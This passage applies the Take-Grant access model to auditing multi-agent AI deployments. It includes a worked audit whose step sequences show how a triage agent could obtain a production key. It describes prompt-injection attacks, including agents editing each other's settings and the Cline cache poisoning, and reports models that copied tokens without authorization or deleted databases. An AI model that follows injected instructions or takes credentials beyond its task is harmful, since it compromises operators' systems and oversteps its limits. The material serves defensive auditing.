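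CHERI and similar systems protect programs on one machine, but agents mostly use services across a network. One common workaround is a broker, a program that holds the keys and makes requests for the agent. The agents in *Caging the Agents* send requests to a proxy running beside them, which adds the key and forwards the request. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a test of a similar arrangement, in which an agent's code named a connection and completed an authenticated call without holding the key. Requests to unrelated sites received no credential.

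CapSeal, the broker that Jin and colleagues built, gives the agent a temporary handle instead of a key. To call a service, the agent opens a session and asks for a specific action, such as sending a POST request to one address. If the broker's policy allows the action, the broker issues a handle. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the session, the destination and the form of the request, then adds the key and sends the request. The handle works only in the session for which the broker issued it, so another agent that reads it can't use it.

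The auditor should remove the take edge only when the broker limits what the agent can do with the key. Hiding the key isn't always enough, because an agent that can have it sign any login request can use it almost as if it held a copy. CapSeal runs remote commands itself because access to a general signing service would still give the agent a powerful channel.

In the graph, the broker holds the rights over the service, and the agent holds "call" over the broker. No take or grant edge connects the two, so the agent can't acquire the broker's rights. This assumes the broker never sends the agent its key, but a fully cooperative broker could do so in its next reply. Strictly, a broker that holds a bearer key and can send text to an agent has a grant edge to that agent.

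Leaving out the edge means trusting the broker's code never to reveal the key. That seems reasonable for a small program that doesn't use a language model and removes credentials from its replies, as CapSeal does, but the auditor should still record the assumption. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticize earlier analyses for considering only the arrangement of the access graph. They write that this limitation is why researchers had "proven" that capability systems can't enforce some basic policies. An auditor who gives every broker its grant edge will reach similarly pessimistic conclusions about every broker.

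### Stores, servers and files that run

Bishop lets whoever applies the model decide whether something is a subject or an object, and this decision is often needed when modeling agents. A memory store may be a simple file or a running service, and a file that one agent edits may later run as a program.

An auditor who is unsure whether M is a subject or an object, and who wants to avoid missing a leak, should treat it as a subject. None of the Take-Grant rules requires a vertex to be an object, so any sequence of steps that works when M is an object also works when M is a subject. Changing an object to a subject can therefore change the can-share answer from "no" to "yes", but never the reverse.

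In the shared store example, the answer depended on this choice. If M is an active memory server, it can create a new folder and offer one token for writing to it and another for reading it. A collects the writing token and puts its own token for F in the folder. B collects the reading token, opens the folder and finds A's token.

Most memory services would probably never work like this. But the can-share test covers what M could do if it cooperated, which is also what M might do after an attacker took it over. If the auditor is confident that M only stores and returns records, the auditor can model M as an object and note this as an assumption.

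Tool servers are easier to classify. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets small programs called servers offer tools to agents. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* explains that a local server can run as a process on the user's machine, with the same privileges as the user or application that launched it. Surapani and colleagues cite research that found MCP servers often run with broad access to the host machine. A tool listed as a weather lookup might therefore be able to read every file the user can.

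An auditor should draw such a server as a subject and give it all the rights of the account it runs under, not only those its tools seem to need. Without a sandbox, an agent and a server under the same account can usually read and write the same folders. Each therefore holds t and g over any of those folders that could contain credentials. The path from one to the other through such a folder is g→ t←, so rights can pass between them even if neither calls the other.

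Files that are later executed are the easiest to model incorrectly. Suppose a coding agent may edit a build script, and a deployment server runs that script every night with keys to the production system. The settings page lists only the agent's permission to write a text file, but when the server runs the script, the resulting process has the production keys and executes instructions the agent wrote. The auditor should therefore draw the script as a subject with the server's rights and give the agent t and g over it, because labelling the agent's edge w would miss the path to production.

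Agents also load "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. Cai and colleagues note that third parties can publish skills and users can install them. If a skill contains code, the auditor can treat it like the build script. A skill that contains only text may change what the agent tries to do, but it transfers no right by itself, so it belongs in the analysis of information flow.

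### When one agent can change another's settings

Configuration files deserve the same suspicion as scripts. In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, change its own settings to stop asking the user for approval. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his site Embrace The Red, warns more generally that an agent that can write files can also alter the settings that restrict it.

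That September, Rehberger demonstrated a version that involves two agents. Willison (2025) reports that coding agents running on the same system, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, can be tricked into modifying each other's configurations. Developers had begun to stop agents from changing their own settings, but this protection fails if a second agent can change them. Rehberger called the attack "cross-agent privilege escalation" and warned that two agents could remove each other's restrictions in a loop. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, independently found the technique and reported that it still worked as agents improved at protecting themselves.

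In Take-Grant terms, permission to write another agent's settings is a grant edge. If agent A can edit agent B's settings, A could give B access by adding a tool connection or one of A's own tokens. Since both agents are subjects, this edge puts them in the same island. By the lemma for grant edges, rights can also pass from B to A, even without a grant edge from B back to A.

The grant rule doesn't cover all of Rehberger's attack, though. Under the rule, A can pass on only rights that A can obtain, but turning off B's approval prompts may allow B to do something neither agent could do before. B already runs under the user's account, which has the new right, and only the approval setting keeps B from using it. So the auditor should draw B with the rights it would have if the prompts were off.

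In the earlier attack, Copilot edited its own settings. The rights it gained must also be in the graph from the beginning, but for a different reason. The take and grant rules apply only to distinct vertices, so an edge from an agent to itself does nothing, and no sequence of steps can represent an agent that grants itself more power.

### When the right edge is unclear

Some permissions don't fit any of these patterns neatly, often because the auditor can't tell how a service behaves. The auditor can then choose the edge that permits more and record the choice. Since extra rights never block a step, the only error this can cause is a false "yes".

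Approval prompts are a common case. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that four asked the user to decide at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a remote browser for which they found no way to set permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) notes that MCP's specification requires the user's consent before a tool runs but leaves enforcement to the application. Users also click "Always Allow" without checking what they are allowing.

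If an edge depends on the user's approval, the auditor should draw it as if the user had approved, because the can-share test assumes that every subject cooperates and the user is a subject. The auditor should also record that the edge depends on an approval prompt, since a careful user might refuse.

A prohibition in an agent's instructions does not remove an edge from the graph. If the system prompt prohibits access to the production database but the agent's token works there, the edge still exists. Michael and Roesner classify permission systems partly by how they enforce their policies, and some rely entirely on the agent's best efforts to comply. The graph should omit an edge only if ordinary software, such as the database itself, would refuse the request.

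A useful record lists the doubtful edge, the evidence for it, the less permissive alternative and the fact that would settle the matter. An entry might record that a memory service is drawn as a subject because it's unclear from its documentation whether it can issue tokens, and that the supplier could answer the question. The auditor can run can-share twice, first with all the doubtful edges and then with the less permissive alternatives. If both runs give the same answer, the doubts don't matter for that question. If the answers differ, the auditor can restore the edges one at a time, or in combination, to find which ones need investigation. The test is fast enough to repeat many times, even on a large graph.

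Adding doubtful rights to the graph is safe when testing can-share, but not when testing can-steal. Can-steal is false whenever x already holds the right in question, so if the auditor adds an edge giving x a doubtful right over y, the test can't show whether x could steal that right. To check for theft, the auditor also needs to run the test without that edge.

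## A worked audit of four agents

The deployment in this audit is invented, and its results come from applying the definitions, not from published findings. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue, is a precedent from ordinary computing. It used an extended version of the model to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system and work out fixes.

### The deployment and its graph

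A company publishes bus timetables online. Its website only reads the production database, P, and the only key that can change P sits in a credential vault, V. The company runs four agents:

- The triage agent, T, reads problem reports from the public and passes work to the coding agent. It can add tool connections to the coding agent's configuration, for example so that the coding agent can open the screenshots that came with a report.
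- The coding agent, C, fixes the company's software. When the software needs a new outside service, C adds that service's settings and credential to a configuration folder, F.
- The deployment agent, D, releases new software and new timetables. It loads settings and credentials from F and keys from V.
- The reporting agent, R, reads F and emails a weekly summary of the current settings to the company's partners.

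Under the policy, neither T nor R may ever hold write access to P. T reads text from strangers, who could try a prompt injection, and R sends email outside the company.

The translation rules give six edges:

| Edge | Rights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| T to C | g | T can add tokens and tool connections to C's configuration |
| C to F | g, w | C can add credentials as well as ordinary settings |
| D to F | t | D can use the credentials it loads from F |
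| D to V | t | D can fetch and use the keys in V |
| V to P | w | V contains the key that can change P |
| R to F | r | R can read the settings but can't use the credentials |

D and R both read F, but their edges differ because F stores encrypted credentials and only D can decrypt them. C can add entries to F but can't read existing ones.

The graph is also correct only if C can't edit the program D uses to release software. Otherwise C would hold take and grant over a program that runs with D's rights, like the build script in the previous section, and would have a much shorter route to P. The graph leaves out the company's engineers because the company trusts them not to pass the right on.

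In real systems, the equivalent of F is often part of the code repository. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, engineers keep the list of allowed MCP servers in settings they check into source control. A coding agent that can edit the repository may therefore be able to add a tool connection for every agent that loads those settings.

### Can the triage agent gain write access?

T's only edge leads to C, so T holds no right over F, V or P. C's only edge leads to a folder. Someone who reviewed the permissions of T and C would find no mention of the production database.

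The can-share test nevertheless gives the answer "yes", because the graph meets all four conditions:

- Source: V holds w over P.
- Collection: D holds t over V, which is a terminal span of one edge.
- Delivery: T is a subject, so it can receive the right itself.
- Connection: the islands are {T, C}, {D} and {R}. C holds g over F and D holds t over F, so the path from C to D reads g→ t←, which is a bridge.

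This sequence of ten steps is a witness:

| Step | Rule | What it would be in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D takes (w to P) from V | The deployment agent fetches the production key from the vault, as it does for every timetable release |
| 2 | C creates n, with t and g over it | The coding agent opens a private online folder that has one key for uploading and another for downloading |
| 3 | C grants (g to n) to F | The coding agent adds the upload key to the configuration folder, as it would add the credential for any new service |
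| 4 | D takes (g to n) from F | The deployment agent loads the upload key along with the other settings |
| 5 | D grants (w to P) to n | The deployment agent uploads a copy of the production key |
| 6 | C takes (w to P) from n | The coding agent downloads the production key |
| 7 | T creates m, with t and g over it | The triage agent opens a second private folder |
| 8 | T grants (g to m) to C | The triage agent adds the second folder's upload key to the coding agent's configuration as a tool connection |
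| 9 | C grants (w to P) to m | The coding agent uploads the production key |
| 10 | T takes (w to P) from m | The triage agent downloads the key and can now change the timetables |

The first six steps carry the right across the bridge from D to C. The last four follow the lemma for grant edges, since T can grant rights to C but can't take them from it directly. In a log, steps 1, 3, 4 and 8 would look like ordinary work, but steps 5 and 9 would look unusual because an agent uploads the production key to somebody else's folder.

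There is also a shorter witness, in which T's folder does all the work:

1. T creates m, with t and g over it.
2. T grants (g to m) to C.
3. C grants (g to m) to F.
4. D takes (g to m) from F.
5. D takes (w to P) from V.
6. D grants (w to P) to m.
7. T takes (w to P) from m.

In this version, C never holds the production key. It only passes on the upload key for a folder, which is close to its normal job. An alarm for C obtaining the production key would catch the ten-step version but miss this one.

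The search that finds these routes also shows that T could gain D's take right over V. If V contains keys to the payroll system or the company's email, T could obtain those too, although the policy mentions only P.

A similar weakness in a real system came to light in February 2026 at Cline, which makes a coding agent. Cline used an AI agent to triage GitHub issues filed by users. Willison (2026), in *6th March 2026*, explains that the triage workflow had no access to the secrets for publishing new releases, which should have limited the harm from a prompt injection. But it shared a cache of software packages with the nightly release workflow, which did have those secrets.

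The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an issue with a malicious title could get the triage agent to install an attacker's package. The package would fill the cache with 11 gigabytes of junk to make GitHub evict the old contents, then save new files that included code for stealing secrets. The release workflow would later load those files from the cache.

In the graph, the cache is more like the build script than like F, because the release workflow runs the cache's contents. On February 17 someone published a malicious version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the publishing token, so the theft may not have followed Khan's route.

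### The reporting agent and the label on one edge

The test gives "no" for R. R's only edge carries r, which is inert, and no take or grant edge enters or leaves R. R can therefore gain rights only over things it creates itself, even if the other three agents do everything they can to help. C could obtain the production key by following the first six steps of the longer witness and save it in F, but R would see only the encrypted version.

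The answer depends entirely on that encryption. Suppose that C sometimes saves a working credential in plain text, perhaps because it was testing a new service and didn't clean up afterwards. R can now use what it reads, so the auditor must change the label on its edge to F from r to t. Nobody has changed R's settings, which still give it permission to read one folder. (If C could read F, its edge would need a t as well.)

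With the new label, the answer becomes "yes". R holds t over F and C holds g over F, so the path from R to C reads t→ g←, which is a bridge. The right then has a complete route from V to D, across F to C, and back across F to R. The first six steps are the same as in the ten-step witness, and two more finish the job:

7. C grants (w to P) to F, by saving the production key in the folder in plain text.
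8. R takes (w to P) from F, by reading it.

T is not involved. C has to take part because R and D both have access to F, but neither can put anything there. The direct path from R through F to D is t→ t←, which is a false bridge. The search from R therefore has to pass through F twice, once on the way to C and once on the way from C to D.

If the plain-text credential is the production key itself, the graph also needs an edge from F to P with the right w. R can then take w in a single step, without help from any other agent.

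Live credentials turn up in settings files often enough that an auditor should check for them. According to *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, from bdtechtalks, the security firm Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. It found Claude Code settings files in 428 of them, and 33 of those files, or about one in 13, contained live credentials. Developers had published these files, so the rate for private folders could well be different. A clean result from a scanning tool doesn't rule out live credentials, because common scanners often miss those inside the text of shell commands that the user approved.

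An agent that reads whole files can also spread credentials it doesn't need. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after repeatedly reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. R would run the same risk each time it wrote its weekly summary.

An auditor who finds a credential in F also needs to know everything the credential can open, which may have little to do with why someone put it there. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, reports that the agent that deleted the database of PocketOS, a startup, found the token in a file unrelated to its task. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* describes the token as broadly scoped, and a single call with it deleted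 the backups along with the database.

### Five possible cuts

A cut is an edge or set of edges whose removal changes the answer from "yes" to "no". T's only route to P uses every take and grant edge in the original graph as well as V's edge to P, so removing any one of these five edges cuts T off from P. The cuts differ in what the company loses and in whether they also stop R, assuming that R holds t over F and that F doesn't contain the production key.

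| Edge removed | Why T can no longer gain w over P | What the company loses | Can R still gain w over P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T's g over C | No take or grant edge touches T | T can't connect C to the screenshots that come with a report | Yes |
| C's g over F | No bridge joins C to D | C can't add credentials, so new services wait for an engineer | No |
| D's t over F | No bridge joins C to D | D can't load any service credential from F, including those already in use | No |
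| D's t over V | No subject can take from V | D can't release new timetables or use any other key in V | No |
| V's w over P | No vertex holds w over P | Nobody can release new timetables | No |

Removing V's right over P is the surest cut but the least useful, because it stops the work the key is for. Removing D's access to V disrupts even more work if D needs other keys there. The company could reduce that disruption with a broker that loads approved timetables into P without giving D the key.

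Removing T's grant right over C would probably cause the least disruption, since C could get the screenshots through a fixed connection that T can't change. But it wouldn't stop R, whose route doesn't pass through T. Removing C's grant right over F stops both agents, but it causes some waiting whenever the software needs a new service. It looks like the best choice for this company, though a company that adds new services every day might reasonably prefer to remove T's grant right and block R's route separately.

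That cut is harder to make in practice than deleting a letter from the graph. C can still write settings in F, and if it can write arbitrary text there, it can write an upload key. D could then read the key and use it, so the auditor would have to put the g back. To make the cut, the company needs ordinary software that accepts only certain settings, with values such as "on", "off" or a number in a narrow range. These limits must be tight, because two cooperating agents could spell out a key in a long enough series of numbers. Asking an engineer to approve each new entry wouldn't count as a cut, since the can-share test assumes that the engineer approves.

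Five edges are easy to compare by hand, but a large organization may have too many. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) addresses this problem in an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines. Its graph has an edge wherever control of one machine, account or group gave an attacker control of another. A program proposed edges to remove, and an administrator accepted or rejected each one. The program learned from these decisions to estimate which other changes would still let people do their jobs. With the changes it identified, an attacker could launch a large-scale attack from 96% fewer machines.

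Many of the easy cuts removed permissions that nobody still needed. Some administrators had moved to other jobs but kept their rights over their old servers, and some machines were open to a whole department because of a single presentation. An auditor of agents can also start with unneeded permissions. If C has never opened a screenshot, removing T's edge disrupts no work.

### Running the test again

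Suppose the company installs the filter on F, and the auditor deletes C's grant right and reruns the test. Both answers are now "no". The search for T starts with the island {T, C} and stops because no take or grant edge leads out of it. The search for R stops at F because the only other edge left there is D's take edge, and following it would make a false bridge.

The auditor should also test the rights that the company wants to keep. D can still gain w over P by taking it from V, so timetable releases will continue. A cut that also stopped D from gaining this right would have broken the deployment.

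The second graph has to come from the live system, because a repair may not do what the people making it intended. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports that Cline removed the triage workflows within 30 minutes after Khan published the weakness on February 9, and began replacing its credentials the next day. But the team deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. By the time they discovered the mistake on February 11, an attacker had already copied the credentials.

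Removing the workflows closed the route into the release system but did not affect copies that had already left. A graph the auditor redrew from the plan would have omitted the stolen token. Likewise, if the production key has ever been in F in plain text, the timetable company must cancel that key at the database as well as fix C's grant right.

### What an auditor can conclude from each answer

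T's "yes" means a route exists if T, C and D all cooperate. It doesn't show how likely they are to do so, and the auditor still has to ask what could lead each agent to cooperate. Prompt injection is one possibility, but agents sometimes move credentials without any attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from internal use in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running. When a remote job couldn't read its cloud files, the model searched hidden credential caches and copied an access token file to the machine running the job. The user hadn't authorized this. OpenAI says such behaviour is rare, but it involves the same kinds of action as steps 1 and 5 of the longer witness.

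A "no" is a much stronger statement about the agents' behaviour. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes asking of every agent deployment, "does this hold when the model is hijacked?" After the cut, the "no" for T holds even if an attacker controls all four models at once.

A "no" can be wrong if the graph is wrong. The answer for R changed because of one label, and a wrong belief about the encryption in F would have hidden the problem. The auditor should therefore report a "no" together with its assumptions. In this audit, the assumptions are that F encrypts its credentials, that the filter works, that C can't edit D's release program, and that no other copy of the production key exists.

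The answer also covers only the written policy, which is about who holds w over P. T might still persuade D to put false timetables into P without holding w itself. Bishop found that some policies need additions to the basic Take-Grant rules before the graph represents them properly. A company that wanted to rule out false timetables would need such additions.

The witness is the most useful result for the engineers, because they can try each step on a copy of the system with a fake key. A failed step shows where the graph differs from the system. For example, the database might accept connections only from D's machine. T's copy of the key would then be useless, and the auditor should no longer treat the key as a bearer credential. Or T might be unable to create a folder that C can write to. The graph can't represent this restriction, because the create rule assumes that every subject can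 always create one, so the auditor would need to check whether an existing folder would work instead.

A failed step doesn't by itself change the answer to "no". If the engineers stopped C from downloading anything from outside folders, the ten-step witness would fail at step 6, but the seven-step witness would still work because it doesn't involve C downloading anything. The auditor has to correct the graph and run the test again.

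A witness is also not a record of what happened. The agents could have used another route, or none. They could have deleted the folders and given up the extra rights afterwards, and Snyder notes that removing rights this way makes it harder to work out later who took part.

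## Theft of rights and how many agents must take part

In the worked audit, the triage agent T could gain write access to the production database P only if T, the coding agent C and the deployment agent D all helped. Can-share assumes that they will. Snyder's can-steal predicate covers a narrower case, in which a party gains a right that no original holder gives away. Snyder also found a way to count the subjects that must act.

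### How much cooperation to expect

Full cooperation is a plausible assumption for a single agent. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) put hostile instructions into material that two small open models read while working as sub-agents. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. Stronger models are vulnerable too. *FrontierBreach*, the security firm PromptArmor's own benchmark, contains successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

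Extra training may not protect agents from prompt injection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that real incidents have been fairly few, but that prompt injection still ranks first among language model risks in the latest ranking by OWASP, a nonprofit that lists common software risks.

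Cooperation by several agents at once is a stronger assumption. The flagship models that Mellafe Zuvic tested attempted the injected action in 19% of trials on average. If T, C and D each did so independently at that rate, all three would do so in about 0.7% of attempts. But an attacker can send T hundreds of problem reports, and the agents aren't independent, because a hijacked T can write the instructions that C reads and agents built on the same model probably share weaknesses. Can-share therefore overstates the risk from any one attempt, but perhaps not the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

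### Taking a right that nobody gives away

Can-steal(α, x, y, G₀) is true if x doesn't hold α over y in the starting graph G₀ and some sequence of the four rules gives x that right without any vertex that holds α over y in G₀ granting (α to y) to another vertex.

The restriction still lets a holder help in other ways. In one of Snyder's graphs, a holder s has grant over the thief and take over a vertex r, and r has take over s. The theft works only if s grants its take right over r to the thief, who can then take (t to s) from r and α from s. Snyder allowed this because someone could trick s into helping, which also fairly describes prompt injection. Snyder also thought a stricter definition of theft, in which holders do nothing at all, was reasonable.

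The theorem replaces this definition with conditions that a program can check. Can-steal(α, x, y, G₀) is true if and only if:

- x doesn't hold α over y in G₀.
- Some subject x′ either is x or has an initial span to x.
- Some vertex s holds α over y in G₀.
- Can-share(t, x′, s, G₀) is true.

The last condition means that the thief must be able to gain the take right over a holder. This is necessary because the first step that gives anyone a new α right over y must be a take from an original holder, and whoever performs it needs t over that holder. A create step can't give that right because y already exists, and a remove step adds nothing. Only an original holder could grant the right at that point, and the definition forbids it.

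Bishop states the last condition in this form. Snyder's version has x in place of x′, which makes no difference when x is a subject but can cause a false alarm when x is an object. Suppose a folder x holds t over another object s, which holds α over y, and the only subject, x′, holds g over the folder. Snyder's conditions are all true, because the folder already holds t over s. But the folder can't act and x′ can't take anything from it, so the folder can't gain α over y.

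In the four-agent graph, T can steal write access to P. The vault V is the only vertex that holds w over P, and the audit showed that T could gain t over V. The seven-step witness from the audit also qualifies as a theft.

If the company removes the vault and gives the production key directly to D, D itself holds w over P. Sharing is still possible, because D can load T's upload key from the configuration folder F and upload the production key as before. Theft is impossible, because nobody holds or can ever gain t over D, which means the write right can leave D only if D grants it.

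D uploads the production key to T's folder under both designs. The answers differ because Snyder's definition treats V as the holder in the first design, and V, as an object, never grants anything. The restriction allows D to give away its take right over V, or even the write right it has just taken from V. By the same definition, D "steals" the key every time it releases a timetable. A company could change can-steal from "yes" to "no" just by moving the key out of the vault, which would not make the database any safer.

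Bishop's rule for allowing sharing while preventing theft has a similar gap. It forbids take edges that point at a subject, which works when subjects hold all the rights that matter. The four-agent graph obeys the rule, but T can still steal from the vault because the vault is an object.

### What a sub-agent can take from its parent

Can-steal is more useful for delegation, where the holder is often an agent. Suppose a parent agent A can write to a customer database and read a folder of documents. It starts a sub-agent S, keeps t and g over S, and gives S only the right to read the folder. Nobody holds t over A.

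S can't steal the right to write to the database, because it would need the take right (t) over A. Can-share is still true, because A can grant S the right in one step. A hijacked sub-agent is therefore limited to the rights its parent gave it, but a hijacked parent can grant any right it holds.

This assumes that A doesn't keep the database key in a file that S can read. If A did, S could take the write right without help.

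Bishop proved a related result for whole trees in which parents may hold take and grant over their descendants but no vertex holds take over an ancestor. In such a tree, one vertex can steal from another only if a common ancestor of the two performs at least one step, so two sub-agents of A can't steal from each other unless A helps.

However, the basic rules don't preserve such a tree. Suppose S has started a sub-agent, S₂, and holds grant over it. A can take (g to S₂) from S and then grant (t to S) to S₂, which lets S₂ take rights from its parent. To prevent this, Bishop changed the take and grant rules so that they never add a take edge pointing up the tree.

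Bishop also distinguished initiating a transfer from cooperating in it. A descendant may in effect request a right, but an ancestor still has to act for the transfer to happen. With AI agents, the request can be a sentence in the report S sends back to A, because A reads that report into its context. A sub-agent that browses the web could pass a prompt injection up to its parent this way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authorization again at every privileged action, since output from an earlier agent doesn't prove that anyone authorized the request.

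Giving S only some of A's rights is an example of attenuation. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines attenuation as requiring a child's capabilities to be a subset of its parent's. It proves by induction that authority can't grow along a chain of delegations, which the grant rule already ensures.

But the subset describes what S holds now. Can-share covers what S could receive later, which attenuation doesn't reduce because A can always grant more. Attenuation limits the harm from a hijacked sub-agent but does little against a hijacked parent. The proof also assumes a single chain of delegation, but Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation among agents can branch and merge, and a sub-agent with two parents may hold a combination of rights that neither parent has.

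*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes an additional limit for shared data. The data's owner caps what any sub-agent may obtain, and the parent can narrow the sub-agent's access further. A hijacked parent couldn't raise the cap, but it could still tell the sub-agent what it had learned.

Tran-Truong and colleagues' DelegateGuard enforces attenuation with ordinary software outside the model. A trusted component turns the user's request into an initial grant, which specifies a purpose, the kinds of data involved, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more levels of delegation are allowed. A sub-agent's grant must stay within its parent's on every point and allow fewer further levels. A monitor checks each proposed action against the grant before it runs.

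In Tran-Truong and colleagues' example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and a sub-agent formats the text. A hostile clause in the contract instructs the sub-agent to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The monitor blocks the request because the sub-agent's grant doesn't include that address.

The monitor blocked all 86 hostile proposals from the two small models, but this was nearly inevitable because each proposal exceeded the grant. Changing the initial grant was a more informative test. None of 45 scripted attacks succeeded under a tight grant, but 30 did when the grant included one outside address added for convenience. The monitor worked the same way both times, so most of the protection depended on someone having written a tight initial grant.

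Tran-Truong and colleagues also ran longer tasks in which Qwen2.5-7B could revise its plan after a refusal. The agents leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked tasks without the monitor and in nine with it. All nine were code reviews in which the sub-agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor can't prevent such leaks if it ignores the content and length of messages. Such a monitor has to treat a harmless comment the same as one containing a secret when both have the same sender, purpose, declared data labels and destination.

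### Counting the conspirators

To count how many subjects have to act, Snyder gives each one an access set. This contains the subject itself and every vertex to which it has an initial or terminal span, so it covers everything the subject can give rights to or take them from without help. In the four-agent graph, the sets are small:

| Agent | Access set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| T | T, C | T can grant rights to C |
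| C | C, F | C can grant rights to F |
| D | D, F, V | D can take rights from F and V |
| R | R | R can only read F |

The conspiracy graph has one vertex for each subject. It joins two subjects if their access sets share a vertex through which a right can pass. A shared vertex doesn't count if both subjects can only take from it or both can only grant to it.

T and C share C itself. C and D share F, since C can put rights into F and D can take them out. The conspiracy graph therefore connects T to C and C to D, and the reporting agent R is unconnected.

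Snyder proved that the minimum number of conspirators is the number of subjects on the shortest suitable path in this graph, counting both ends. A suitable path starts at x or at a subject with an initial span to x, and ends at a subject that either holds the right or has a terminal span to a vertex that does. T has to acquire the right itself because nobody can grant to it, and only D can take from V. The shortest path is therefore T, C, D, and the minimum is three.

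The ten-step and seven-step witnesses both use exactly these three agents. The design without a vault also needs three, so the count depends less than can-steal does on where the key is. In the version of the audit where R can use credentials from F, the minimum for R is also three, along the path R, C, D. The parent A can give its rights to its sub-agent without another agent's help, so the minimum there is one.

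Snyder's result also lets an auditor check what happens if a particular agent never cooperates. The auditor can treat a subject that never acts as an object, deleting it from the conspiracy graph but leaving it in the other agents' access sets. Every path from T to V's key passes through C and D. If the company replaced D with a simple release program that text can't steer, T could no longer reach the key. Can-share would still return "yes" if it assumed that every subject cooperates.

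In the earlier example, the shared store M counts as a third conspirator when it is a running service. Both agents can only take from M, so the conspiracy graph doesn't join them directly.

A right can also pass through an agent that does nothing. UC Davis' *Lecture 3, April 3* (2026) works through a graph with eight subjects in which x can gain the right to read z with four conspirators. In the five-step witness, one conspirator grants the right to subject d and another takes it from d, but d never acts. An agent whose credential store others can read and write could be used in the same way, and its own record of actions would not include the transfer.

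Human approval can add a conspirator. Suppose D can't fetch the production key unless an engineer, E, approves. The auditor can model this by giving the take right over V to E instead of D, and giving E the grant right over D. The shortest path is now T, C, D, E, and the minimum number of conspirators rises to four. E counts as a conspirator even if E approves the request in good faith.

In general, the count is the number of parties that must act, which may be larger than the number an attacker must hijack. For example, D loads settings from F as part of its ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't need to hijack D. An attacker might also persuade several agents in turn with a single injected message.

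Finding the shortest path takes linear time, but building the conspiracy graph as Snyder describes it takes about n² operations for n subjects, which is manageable for a few thousand agents. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) gives a corresponding count of the subjects who must take part in sharing information, and uses it to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft over a network.

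### Putting costs on the steps

Some routes may be easier to use than others with the same number of conspirators. Frank and Bishop (1996), in *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System*, added weights to the model so that investigators could examine the most likely routes first. Their method applies the rules until no new right appears, which takes on the order of V⁴ operations for V vertices. It then assigns a weight to each use of a rule or to each edge, and uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the route with the lowest total weight.

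The way costs are assigned can change which witness has the lower cost. Frank and Bishop compare two witnesses in an example about information flowing over a network. When each use of a rule has a cost, the first witness costs 4 and the second 5. When edges have costs instead, and one edge in the first witness has a very high cost, the first costs 3,012 and the second 26. An edge might be given a high cost because someone is watching it. Frank and Bishop give the example of software pirates who would send messages by a longer route to avoid a site run by the Software Publishers' Association.

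If the steps are independent, the auditor can find the most probable route with Dijkstra's algorithm by giving each step that succeeds with probability p a weight of −log p. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the route with the lowest total weight is the most probable one. Frank and Bishop would have preferred to use probabilities but decided against it because they overestimated the difficulty of this problem. They believed it was as hard as finding the longest path in a graph, for which no fast algorithm is known.

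For AI agents, it probably makes more sense to assign a weight to each agent than to each step, since an agent that follows an injection once may well perform several steps. The auditor can put these weights on the vertices of the conspiracy graph and look for the path with the lowest total weight. Snyder's count is the special case in which every agent has weight 1.

Suppose the timetable company adds a second coding agent with the same edges as C but a cheaper model. The cheaper models in Mellafe Zuvic's study attempted the injected action 60% of the time on average. If the agents are independent and the other two conspirators each do so 19% of the time, the chance of success is 2.2% through the new agent, compared with 0.7% through C. The new agent therefore makes the system weaker, even though the minimum number of conspirators is still three.

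### Measurements from three coding agents

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures much the same quantity in real products without using Take-Grant. It covers 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. It lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and determines who could bring about each one from the products' source code and experiments in simulated environments.

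For each outcome, they looked for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups whose members can bring about the outcome together but couldn't if any one of them dropped out. The members may include the user, the main agent and a model that reviews requests. The size of the smallest coalition corresponds to Snyder's minimum number of conspirators, except that an outcome doesn't have to involve anyone gaining a new right.

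| Configuration | Outcomes reachable, out of 599 | Smallest coalition, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
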